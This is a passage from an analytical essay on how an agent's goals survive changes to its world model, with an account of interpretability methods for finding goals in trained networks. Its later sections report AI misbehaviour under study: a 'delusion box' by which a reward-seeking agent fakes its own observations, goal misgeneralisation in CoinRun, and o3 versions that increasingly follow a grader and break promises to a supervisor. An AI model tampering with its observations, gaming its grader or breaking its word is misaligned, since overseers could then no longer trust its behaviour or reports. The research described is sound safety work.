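De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old states but less well for the new ones. A round trip that starts in the new middle cell ends there with a probability of only 0.276, because the old model's four states can't represent all five new states separately. This doesn't affect a goal about the right end, but it would affect other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, new cell 2 would get a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The agent would then value the middle cell, which it had never considered,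 about half as much as the cell it wanted.

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. The relevant structure is which signals each state produces and which states the agent can reach from it by which actions. This is very close to Block's conceptual role, which runs from the sensors to the motors. The calculation doesn't use the agent's history, so two agents with the same pair of models get the same φ even if one trained on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. The method therefore preserves role, though the paper doesn't describe it that way.

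Structure doesn't always determine a single map. Suppose the corridor is a ring of four identical cells with no markings, and the agent wants to be in one of them, where it once found a charger. A map that shifts every cell one place round scores as well as one that leaves every cell in place. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), Field discusses a similar mathematical case from Robert Brandom. A community that developed complex numbers on its own has two symbols for the square roots of −1, and no fact settles which of them we should translate as *i*, because *i* and −*i* have the same structure. The ring differs because the agent has actually been in the cell with the charger, so its history could pick out that cell even though its model can't.

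### A wall that has moved

Role and referent seem to agree in the five-cell corridor, but they differ if the story changes slightly. In a version De Blanc doesn't consider, the corridor always had five cells, but a partition stood after cell four while the agent was acquiring its goal. The agent took the partition for the right end. Somebody has since removed it, and the new model includes all of this.

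Cell five now has the role that the old right end had, because the agent sees a right end there and can't go any further. If the goal keeps its role, the agent goes to cell five. But the agent was in cell four every time it achieved its goal in the past. If its symbol for the goal referred to that place, preserving the referent sends it to cell four.

De Blanc's method can't give the second answer. If φ mapped new cell four to the old right end, the old model would predict that the agent sees a right end there, but the agent sees neither end, so the divergence would be infinite. Adding the partition's history to the new model wouldn't change this, because cell four would still produce the wrong signal.

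The paper mentions that the agent might stand one step from the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected, but calls this "stretching plausibility a bit". With the partition in the story, this is plausible. Cells two, three and four now look the same, so the agent would also have to find cell four this way, by walking to the right end and taking one step back.

There are three reasons to choose cell five. If someone had told the agent in words to stand at the right end, that instruction would now refer to cell five. A goal defined by its role also applies in corridors the agent has never visited, while a goal tied to cell four of one corridor applies only there. Finally, the translation requires only the two models, which the agent has, and not the agent's history, which may be lost.

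The case for cell four is strongest if something about that place mattered. Perhaps the engineers wanted the agent to guard a fire alarm on the wall there. An agent that follows the role is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who wants it away from the alarm can take down a partition, and the agent would leave while believing that it was still doing its job.

As with the tank robot, how the engineers scored the agent may settle the matter. Points from a pressure plate under cell four would favour reading the goal as that place, and points from a camera that recognised an end wall would favour reading it as the end of the corridor. But an agent could have been trained with both, and they would always have given the same result while the partition stood.

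Block's test for names, which relies on people's views about imaginary cases, doesn't help much here. An agent with the four-cell model can't represent a wall that moves, so it had no disposition either way before the crisis and could consider the question only once it had the new model.

The agent could ask the engineers. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 that they meant the end of the corridor and 0.4 that they meant cell four, and success is worth 1. Going to cell five has an expected utility of 0.6. Asking first and then going to the right cell is worth 1, so the agent should ask unless doing so would reduce its utility by more than 0.4. This assumes that the engineers meant one or the other. If they never thought about the partition, they would have to decide now, and their answer would be a new instruction rather than a fact about the agent's old goal.

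### Goals about Newton's mass

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that "mass" as Newtonians used it *partially* refers to each of two quantities in relativity theory and doesn't determinately refer to either. One is proper mass, or rest mass, which is the same at every speed. The other is relativistic mass, which is momentum divided by velocity and grows as an object speeds up.

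Field explains the reasoning more fully in his 2000 paper, using the term "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. They didn't distinguish mass from weight, and the two are almost perfectly correlated at the Earth's surface, so their use of the term favoured neither. It would be odd to say that the term stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one stone heavier than another. Field concludes that it "sort of stood for" both having more mass and having more weight. If one object has more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier. But if an object on the Moon has more mass and less weight than an object on Earth, there is no fact about which of them is heavier in the old sense.

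Applied to goals, this gives a goal conditions under which it is clearly achieved, others under which it clearly isn't, and a gap between them. Suppose an agent with a Newtonian model runs a machine that keeps particles circulating in a ring, and its goal is for the ring to contain a mass of at least 100 units. The agent then learns relativity theory. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass, so:

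| Rest mass in the ring | Relativistic mass | Is the goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Below 100 | No |
| 80 up to 100 | 100 up to 125 | Only if "mass" means relativistic mass |
| 100 or more | 125 or more | Yes |

A cautious agent can satisfy the goal under either meaning of "mass" by keeping a rest mass of 100 units in the ring. But if the goal is for the mass to be *exactly* 100 units, the agent could be sure of success only by stopping the particles, because rest mass and relativistic mass are equal only for particles that aren't moving. If the goal is to make the mass as large as possible, the choice between the two quantities affects everything the agent does, because it can increase relativistic mass just by speeding up the particles already there.

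Preserving the role doesn't settle what a goal about mass becomes in relativity, because two quantities each keep part of that role. In Newton's theory, an object's mass doesn't change with its speed, and its mass times its velocity is its momentum. In relativity, rest mass has the first property and relativistic mass has the second. Relativistic mass also depends on the frame of reference, so a goal about it is incomplete until somebody chooses a frame, a choice that Newtonian mass doesn't require.

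Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, treats changes like the one from Newton to Einstein as the hardest for an agent's goals, and holds that the agent has to understand the theories behind its concepts, since neither logical analysis nor further observation is enough. But an agent that understood relativity perfectly could convert rest mass into relativistic mass and still not know which one to aim at, because that requires a decision about the goal.

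On one view of such cases, there is a fact that the agent doesn't know. Timothy Williamson holds that vague questions have definite answers that we can't discover, and Field assumes that this view would also cover what "heavier than" stood for. The agent would then have a definite goal that it could never identify, which Field finds "beyond belief". The difference between the two views matters little to the engineers, since neither gives them anything to investigate.

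Many goals will keep their referents when a theory changes. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that reference is stable when no other possible referent is close to the original. Similarly, if each coin in a bag weighs about 5 grams and the contents weigh 51 grams, there must be ten coins, because a bag can't hold 10.2 coins. Thomas Kuhn thought that "mass" referred to something different after Einstein, and Norton replies that such examples fail if the possible referents are far enough apart.

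Whether it matters that a goal's referent is indeterminate depends on what the agent is doing. Water swirling round a tank at 10 metres a second has a relativistic mass that exceeds its rest mass by less than one part in a thousand trillion, so a tank robot with a goal about mass would never have to choose between the two. Designers could look in advance for other quantities that a goal's terms fail to distinguish, but they wouldn't find them all. Field points out that future physicists may draw distinctions that we can't yet draw, and our own terms may turn out to be indeterminate as a result.

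### When the term refers to nothing

An agent may also discover that the thing it was aiming at doesn't exist. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent whose goal is to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

The sister doesn't exist, so the goal has no referent to preserve. Preserving its role could make the agent bring home a woman who looks like the family photographs. A utility maximiser with neither option might not stop. Suppose it has a credence of 0.999999 that there is no sister. If she doesn't exist, no action can help, so all its actions get the same utility. Its choice then depends entirely on the one-in-a-million case in which she exists and somebody has hidden the records. It might spend all its resources searching for her.

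Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a larger version of this mistake. The agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they let it consider only universes in which atoms are basic. When it sees the results of nuclear experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer in a world of basic atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding it false evidence. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. Arbital compares this to an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as not caring what happens in them.

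When physicists found that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, we took this as a discovery about carbon, not as proof that there is no carbon. But we say that there is no phlogiston and that there are no witches. Whether scientists have explained a thing or shown that it doesn't exist seems to depend on how much of the old role something real still fills, and on whether people were in contact with that real thing when they used the word.

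Filling part of the role isn't enough, as an example from Pärnpuu shows. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval machine that has the goal of killing witches, because its builders think witches cause disease, and that measures its success by how much disease there is. Nobody is a witch, but many people were called witches, feared and blamed for illness. Translating the goal by finding the best match to the role would pick out those people, and the machine would go on killing them.

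Pärnpuu finds it hard to see how the machine could justify moving from witches to bacteria. Whether it could depends on its goal. If it wants to reduce disease, killing witches is only a means, and the machine has to correct a belief about what works. If it wants to kill witches as an end in itself, bacteria are no substitute, and it has lost its goal.

People can be in either position. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a whole set of preferences. In one of Pärnpuu's examples, a former Christian goes on helping the poor. This person needs only a new reason, because there are still poor people to help. Someone who aimed to please her dead ancestors is in a harder position once she stops believing they can be pleased. She might give up the family rituals, keep them out of respect, or decide that "pleasing the ancestors"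 had always meant living decently. Her old goal doesn't determine which of these different goals she should now have.

### Goals defined by sensor signals or descriptions

One way to avoid ontological crises is to define the goal by the agent's own sensor signals, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel, whatever it believes about where they come from. A goal defined this way keeps both its role and its referent through any change of model, but only because it never referred to anything beyond the sensor.

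De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent care about what it changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) uses an argument by Ring and Orseau to show how an agent that pursues reward could go wrong. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, as a wet rag against the sensor would for the tank robot. If the agent would average a reward of 0.9 without the box and 1 with it, then by their reasoning it will use the box once it is more than about 91% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring.

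Hibbard proposes that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he observes. A film on television changes his observations without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

The designer doesn't know what the learned model will look like, so the goal has to start as a set of specifications that the agent matches to structures in the model. To specify a person, the designer might supply a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

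A specification is a description, so matching mostly preserves a goal's role. It can also preserve the referent if the description mentions the right history, such as "the cell where you stood when the partition was up", but the designer has to know which facts to include. Hibbard's calculation is also risky because utility depends on the single most probable model. If two models are almost equally probable and the specifications match different things in them, one new observation could switch the agent from one goal to the other. Averaging over both models would make the change more gradual.

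Arbital describes two ways an agent could find diamond in a world model that keeps changing. It could search for anything that fits a description of carbon's structure, which preserves the goal's role. Or it could search for whatever caused certain pictures of diamonds, which aims at the referent, but a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the camera.

Both methods leave hard cases. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that had never heard of neutrons can't have had a view on whether diamonds made of it count. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, since we could know all about chimpanzee brains and still not know how much to care about chimpanzees. It recommends that the agent ask its programmers about such cases. But the agent must first find its programmers in the new model, and if it defined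 them as things made of atoms, it has the same problem.

A commenter on the page objects that the whole difficulty comes from writing the goal directly into one model of the world. The commenter argues that the agent must have learned what a programmer is, and can use the same method again after its model of physics changes. This seems right about programmers and probably about diamonds, because most ways of learning would lead to the same answer there. But in the partition case, an agent that relearns its goal from its old records finds that it always succeeded in cell four, which was always the right end, so the records fit both goals equally well.

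This problem can arise without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent is likely to meet it much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth calls a related difficulty the *pointers problem*. People care about *latent variables* in their model of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy. An AI system could predict everything people observe using a model with quite different latent variables. It is unclear what it would mean for such a system to pursue what people want.

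Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment, and both models include two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. The theorem assumes two things:

1. **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same probabilities to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
2. **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of the latent variable. The latent explains everything that connects them.

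Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might use that meets these conditions. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone determines its value, and so does X₂ alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Temperature is an example. Two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can learn it from either one, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

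If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, then her latent is part of what they have in common. Everything they have in common has to go through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines hers too. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because both satisfy mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each observable must determine her latent by itself.

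If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The result of the first batch can almost always be worked out from the second, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty, where 1 bit would mean a complete guess. By the theorem, anyone who knew the coin's bias could then work out Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

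Wentworth and Lorell discuss concepts and scientific theories, not goals, but their result also applies to goals if Alice is an agent's old model and Bob is its new one. If the goal concerns a natural latent, there is a function *g* that turns the new latent into the old one, so U∘*g* is a utility function for the new model. This has the same form as de Blanc's translation, except that *g* is guaranteed to exist, whereas de Blanc searches for the best fit.

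Suppose the tank robot has a sensor and a scale under the tank. Either device nearly always shows whether the tank is full, and their errors are independent. "The tank is full" is then approximately a natural latent, so it should survive an upgrade to any model that explains how the two readings are connected. "The tank is full of water" isn't a natural latent if the robot thinks the liquid might be a coolant that affects both devices in the same way, because neither reading would show which liquid is in the tank.

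The theorem's conditions involve only probabilities, like Field's definition of conceptual role. The robots in plants A and B therefore have the same natural latents, and the theorem preserves role. Something other than the theorem must determine what the observables refer to.

The agreement condition also limits the theorem's use, because agents often change their models after the old one makes wrong predictions, and then the two models don't agree. A goal about mass is safe for slow objects, where Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same observations, but the theorem gives no guarantee for particles at 60% of the speed of light. In the corridor, the old model predicts that a step to the right from cell four leaves the agent where it is, and the new model predicts that it moves to cell five. The models agree only about the time when the partition was up. During that time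 "in cell four" and "at the right end" always had the same value, so a guarantee that covers only that period doesn't determine where the agent should stand now.

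## Measuring role and reference in a trained agent

A real trained network has no labelled symbol like the tank robot's W. Engineers who want to know its goals have to find the relevant activity among thousands or millions of numbers, then work out what that activity does and what it stands for.

### Information and use

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two principles that theories of mental content often combine, one about what lies upstream of a state and one about what lies downstream. On the *information* principle, a state represents a thing if it correlates with that thing under the right conditions, which might be those of training. On the *use* principle, a state represents a thing, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

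Researchers test whether a network's internal activity carries a piece of information by training a classifier, called a *probe*, to read that information from the activity. If the probe is accurate, the activity correlates with the information. They test whether the network uses the information with *interventions*, in which they change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes as they would expect if the activity had that content.

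The usual example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, without the board, and learned to continue the list. After training, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

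The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained model didn't come simply from computing the board from traces of the moves.

For the intervention, they adjusted the model's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learn the board's layout from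 lists of moves.

How accurately a probe reads the board depends on how researchers label the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used simpler probes that only take weighted sums of the network's activity. These probes got at most 75% of squares right with the labels "black" and "white", but up to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours", assigned from the point of view of the player about to move. On any given turn, both pairs of labels pick out the same discs, so the difference in accuracy reflects how the network represents the discs, not which discs it represents.

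### Why neither test isolates a factor

Probes measure information and interventions measure use. Information is not a very good match for reference, and use is not a very good match for conceptual role, so neither method measures one of the two factors well.

Correlation in one environment doesn't single out a referent. Suppose the tank robot's sensor is wrong about the water one time in a hundred. A probe that reads only the sensor's signal will still be 99% accurate at predicting whether the tank is full of water. In 10,000 recorded moments, the sensor will be wrong in about 100. Only those moments can show whether the probe is reading the water or the signal, and this probe will get all of them wrong. Correlations with sensory input are also part of conceptual role as Block defines it, so a probe doesn't measure reference alone.

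An intervention shows only part of a role, because it shows the effects of one change in the situations tested, while a role also covers situations that never arise. The use principle also requires more than a role, because the behaviour must be *directed at* a particular thing, whereas Block's roles end at motor output.

The Othello network illustrates the gap between internal evidence and reference, although none of these researchers discusses the point. Black always moves first in Othello, but the lists of moves don't mention colours. If the custom had been for white to move first, the lists would have been the same, and the same training would have produced the same network. The correct labels for the probes would then have been the other way round. This is a Twin Earth case with a real network, and no probe or edit could settle which colour a disc has. (A network that represents discs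 only as "mine" and "yours" avoids the problem, because those labels don't depend on colour.)

### A procedure for goals

The following procedure combines methods from several studies, none of which sets it out in this form:

1. Find a candidate goal representation.
2. Change it, and record what happens to the agent's plans and choices.
3. Separate properties that coincided in training, and see which one the agent pursues.
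4. Examine the training history to choose among the referents that remain.

Engineers can learn about a representation's role by finding it and changing it, and they can rule out some referents by separating properties that usually occur together. They can also use training history to distinguish referents that affect the agent in exactly the same way, but only with a theory of what fixes reference.

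### Finding a candidate

Probing is harder for goals than for beliefs. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answers. They can check whether a square holds a black disc, but Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

A probe also can't detect a goal that never changes, because the activity has nothing to correlate with. If the tank robot has always had the goal of a full tank, the engineers can't compare moments when it had this goal with moments when it didn't. They could train it to fill the tank to different levels on command and then probe for the level. That would show where the robot represents how much liquid it aims for, but not which liquid.

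Researchers often vary the location of a goal instead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small grids to a goal square, one step at a time. They trained probes to read the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason. Even on the largest grids, 15 squares wide, the goal position the probes predicted was off by less than two squares on average.

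But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, at least at that location. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on a version of the grid in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Doing this at a single layer, at points like those where the probes had worked, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activity at every layer at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the answer.

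These experiments were preliminary, and the model may store several copies of the position, in which case changing one would do nothing. So the failed edits don't prove that the model never uses the information. Still, an engineer who had only the probe's score would have been too confident about having found the goal.

Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were correct on the maps decoded by the probes. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the right goal and a wrong map. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, so the decoded map is at best a rough version of what the model acts on.

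### Changing it

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inside of a version of the mouse's neural network that was trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. This mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and its distance from the cheese helped predict which.

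Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control that measures how often the replacement disturbs the mouse for reasons unrelated to where the cheese is.

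The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting just one of 32,768 numbers to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations, but the channels may instead represent the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. After an edit, the mouse behaved as though the cheese were somewhere else, as we would expect if the edit had changed that belief and left the goal of reaching the cheese alone. An edit that changed the goal itself would have to send the mouse somewhere else while its information about the cheese stayed the same.

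The engineers can use the attitude role to tell a goal from a belief. If they strengthen the tank robot's belief that the tank is full, it should leave the valve alone. If they strengthen its goal of having a full tank, it should try harder to fill it, for example by working round a jammed valve it would otherwise have given up on.

Recording the agent's plans also helps, because an edit that changes one movement might only have disturbed a reflex. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They probed for concepts that matter to planning, examined how plans form in the agent's activity, and used interventions to verify that the plans affect what it does. If one edit to the tank robot changed a whole sequence of actions, and the new sequence made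 sense as a way to reach a different outcome, that would be much better evidence of a goal than a change in one valve movement.

Edits can also have effects that are hard to predict from a representation's apparent content. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers pushed a model's activity towards a pattern they associated with automated rather than human grading. A tool for reading the pattern listed mostly code formatting and words about computers. The model's personality changed more broadly, and the researchers doubt that the list would have helped anyone predict this.

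### Separating what coincided in training

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and rewarded the agent only for reaching it. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues an unintended goal.

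The agent could have been running to the end to reach the wall or just to move right. To distinguish these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so "right" fits its behaviour better than "the wall".

The agent also has a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have got a different answer from one who watched the agent run.

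In one of the maze experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Before that choice, "yellow thing" and "line" had described its behaviour equally well.

Counting successes can hide all this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was in a new place, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate alone doesn't show that it was often pursuing the coin.

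Language models can be distracted by similar cues. In one version of their grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door for it to open. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from text that keys mean progress in games.

Separating the properties in the world isn't enough to show which of the three goals the tank robot has. Coolant makes it stop in every case, because even a robot whose goal is water will mistake the coolant for water. A mistake of this kind can't explain the CoinRun agent's behavior, because the coin was visible on the screen.

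So the engineers have to separate the properties in the robot's *beliefs*. The simple robot has no way to represent the difference, but the robot with the better model does. Suppose it believes whatever the engineers tell it. They could then offer it these choices:

| What the robot believes | If it wants water | If it wants whatever triggers the sensor | If it wants the sensor to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
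| The pipe carries coolant, which triggers the sensor | Leaves the valve shut | Opens the valve | Opens the valve |
| The pipe carries very pure water, which doesn't trigger the sensor | Opens the valve | Leaves the valve shut | Leaves the valve shut |
| The pipe carries ordinary water, but a wet rag would be quicker | Opens the valve | Opens the valve | Uses the rag |

Each of the three goals predicts a different pattern. The first two rows test the same distinction, so if the robot leaves the valve shut in both, the engineers should suspect that it doesn't believe them, or that they haven't listed its real goal. The engineers should also stop the robot from learning during the tests, because a few informative cases can change the goal they are trying to measure. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation,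 and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to OpenAI's language model o3. It used four versions of the model from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. During such a run, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that seeks high scores will behave like one that tries to do what people want.

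The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what different parties prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or guessed that it was a test.

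They trained two copies of each version. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions if users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

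The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one whose style doesn't depend on either. (For most comparisons the researchers used a logarithmic version, so that styles the model already used nearly always or almost never could still count.)

The longer paper on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains why the documents set two parties against each other. In earlier tests, the documents described only one party's preference. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law prefers comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. It followed EU law's preference only because it took the leadership to share it.

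The researchers trained 36 copies of each version of o3, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Results for pairs without the grader changed little, so the later versions probably hadn't just become better at absorbing the documents or more deferential to everyone. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

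A further test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

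The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. Most of its change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its word. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify which was which. They mostly succeeded, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training rather than the measurement. That is plausible, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but it is also convenient. Better evidence for the method comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. Both moved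 towards the grader. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and they could understate the grader's influence if the model didn't recall the documents during a task. Within those limits, they are good evidence about role, because they show that a belief about the grader affects the model's choices, and does so more strongly later in training. A probe that found the concept of a grader in the model's activity would not have shown this effect or its growth.

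### Several referents for "the grader"

The experiment doesn't show what the late version of o3 was pursuing. The invented documents describe an OpenAI program that scores code. Højmark and colleagues expect a capable model to have a matching concept already, because a grader assigns its reward, but they accept that a mismatch could distort the results. They used the same documents on Kimi K2.5, which OpenAI didn't make, and point out that "OpenAI Leadership" may not be a natural authority for that model.

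Even if the concepts match, the goal could be about the number the grader produces, the approval of whoever checks the work, or a good result on whatever test the model thinks it is taking. These occurred together throughout training. The researchers count reward models, evaluation graders and monitors as graders, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

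Internal evidence would narrow this down, but probably not to one candidate. Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represents easily exploited training environments differently from those that are harder to exploit. Pushing the model's activity away from its representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So researchers can detect the grader representation, and it affects what the model does. But if the score, the approval and the test result always occurred together, the same activity would correlate with all three, and the same edit would reduce the pursuit of all three.

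Researchers could try to separate these candidates too. For example, they could teach one copy of a model that a program sets the score and that people never see it, and teach another copy that people read every answer but nothing changes the model's score. Each test removes some candidates, but new ones are easy to invent, such as approval on weekdays. We can reasonably ignore that one because nothing in the model's training or behaviour suggests it, but doing so relies on a judgement about which explanation is simpler, and the tests alone don't supply that judgement.

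### What the training history adds

Engineers could read the tank robot's scoring code to see whether points came from the sensor or from a laboratory test for water. Sometimes they can also repeat the training with one thing changed, as Langosco and colleagues did when they trained a series of agents and varied how often the coin was in a random place.

CoinRun also shows why history shouldn't by itself decide what a goal refers to. Reward in that game came only from the coin. If a goal always referred to whatever earned reward, the agent would have wanted the coin and been wrong about how to get it. That is hard to believe of an agent that runs past a coin in plain view. It makes more sense to use the tests of role to rule out candidates first, and to use history only to choose among those that remain.

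If the robot with the better model leaves the valve shut for coolant, opens it for very pure water, and ignores the rag, its goal seems to be about water. But the goal might still be about any liquid that passes the laboratory's test, which could include heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen). If the plant never used heavy water, the training records show that the robot earned every point with ordinary water. Someone who thinks causal history fixes reference will conclude that the goal is about ordinary water. Someone who thinks a state refers to whatever training selected it to detect may answer that heavy water would have earned just as much reward. Both are interpreting the same records, so the engineers have to choose a theory before they can learn anything more from the records.

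For the simple robots in plants A and B, history must almost entirely determine which liquid each robot's goal concerns. If the engineers bring both robots into one laboratory, every probe will give the same readings, every edit will have the same effects, and the robots will make the same choices. If the goals nevertheless concern different liquids, any test that identifies a particular liquid from the robots alone must be wrong about at least one of them.

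Chalmers suggests including facts about a system's environment when interpreting it, and using descriptions like "the clear liquid around here" when those facts aren't available. For the two robots, that description could be "the liquid it trained with", but an engineer who found one in a warehouse with no records still wouldn't know which liquid to put in its tank.

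## Which factor a claim about an AI's alignment constrains

People who call an AI system *aligned* mean roughly that it does what they want. They might be thinking of how it responds to its inputs, which the engineer in the warehouse could test, or of what it is trying to achieve, which she couldn't determine without records.

### Four claims about the tank robots

We can use the two-factor theory to sort claims about alignment by asking whether a claim that is true of one robot must also be true of the other. The philosophers who developed the theory never used it this way.

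"Given these inputs, it will choose this action" is a claim about role, as long as the inputs are signals and the action is a motor output. This is because internally identical systems that receive the same inputs do the same thing, or have the same chance of doing it if their choices are partly random. The claim fixes only a small part of the role, because very different internal workings can produce the same action from the same inputs.

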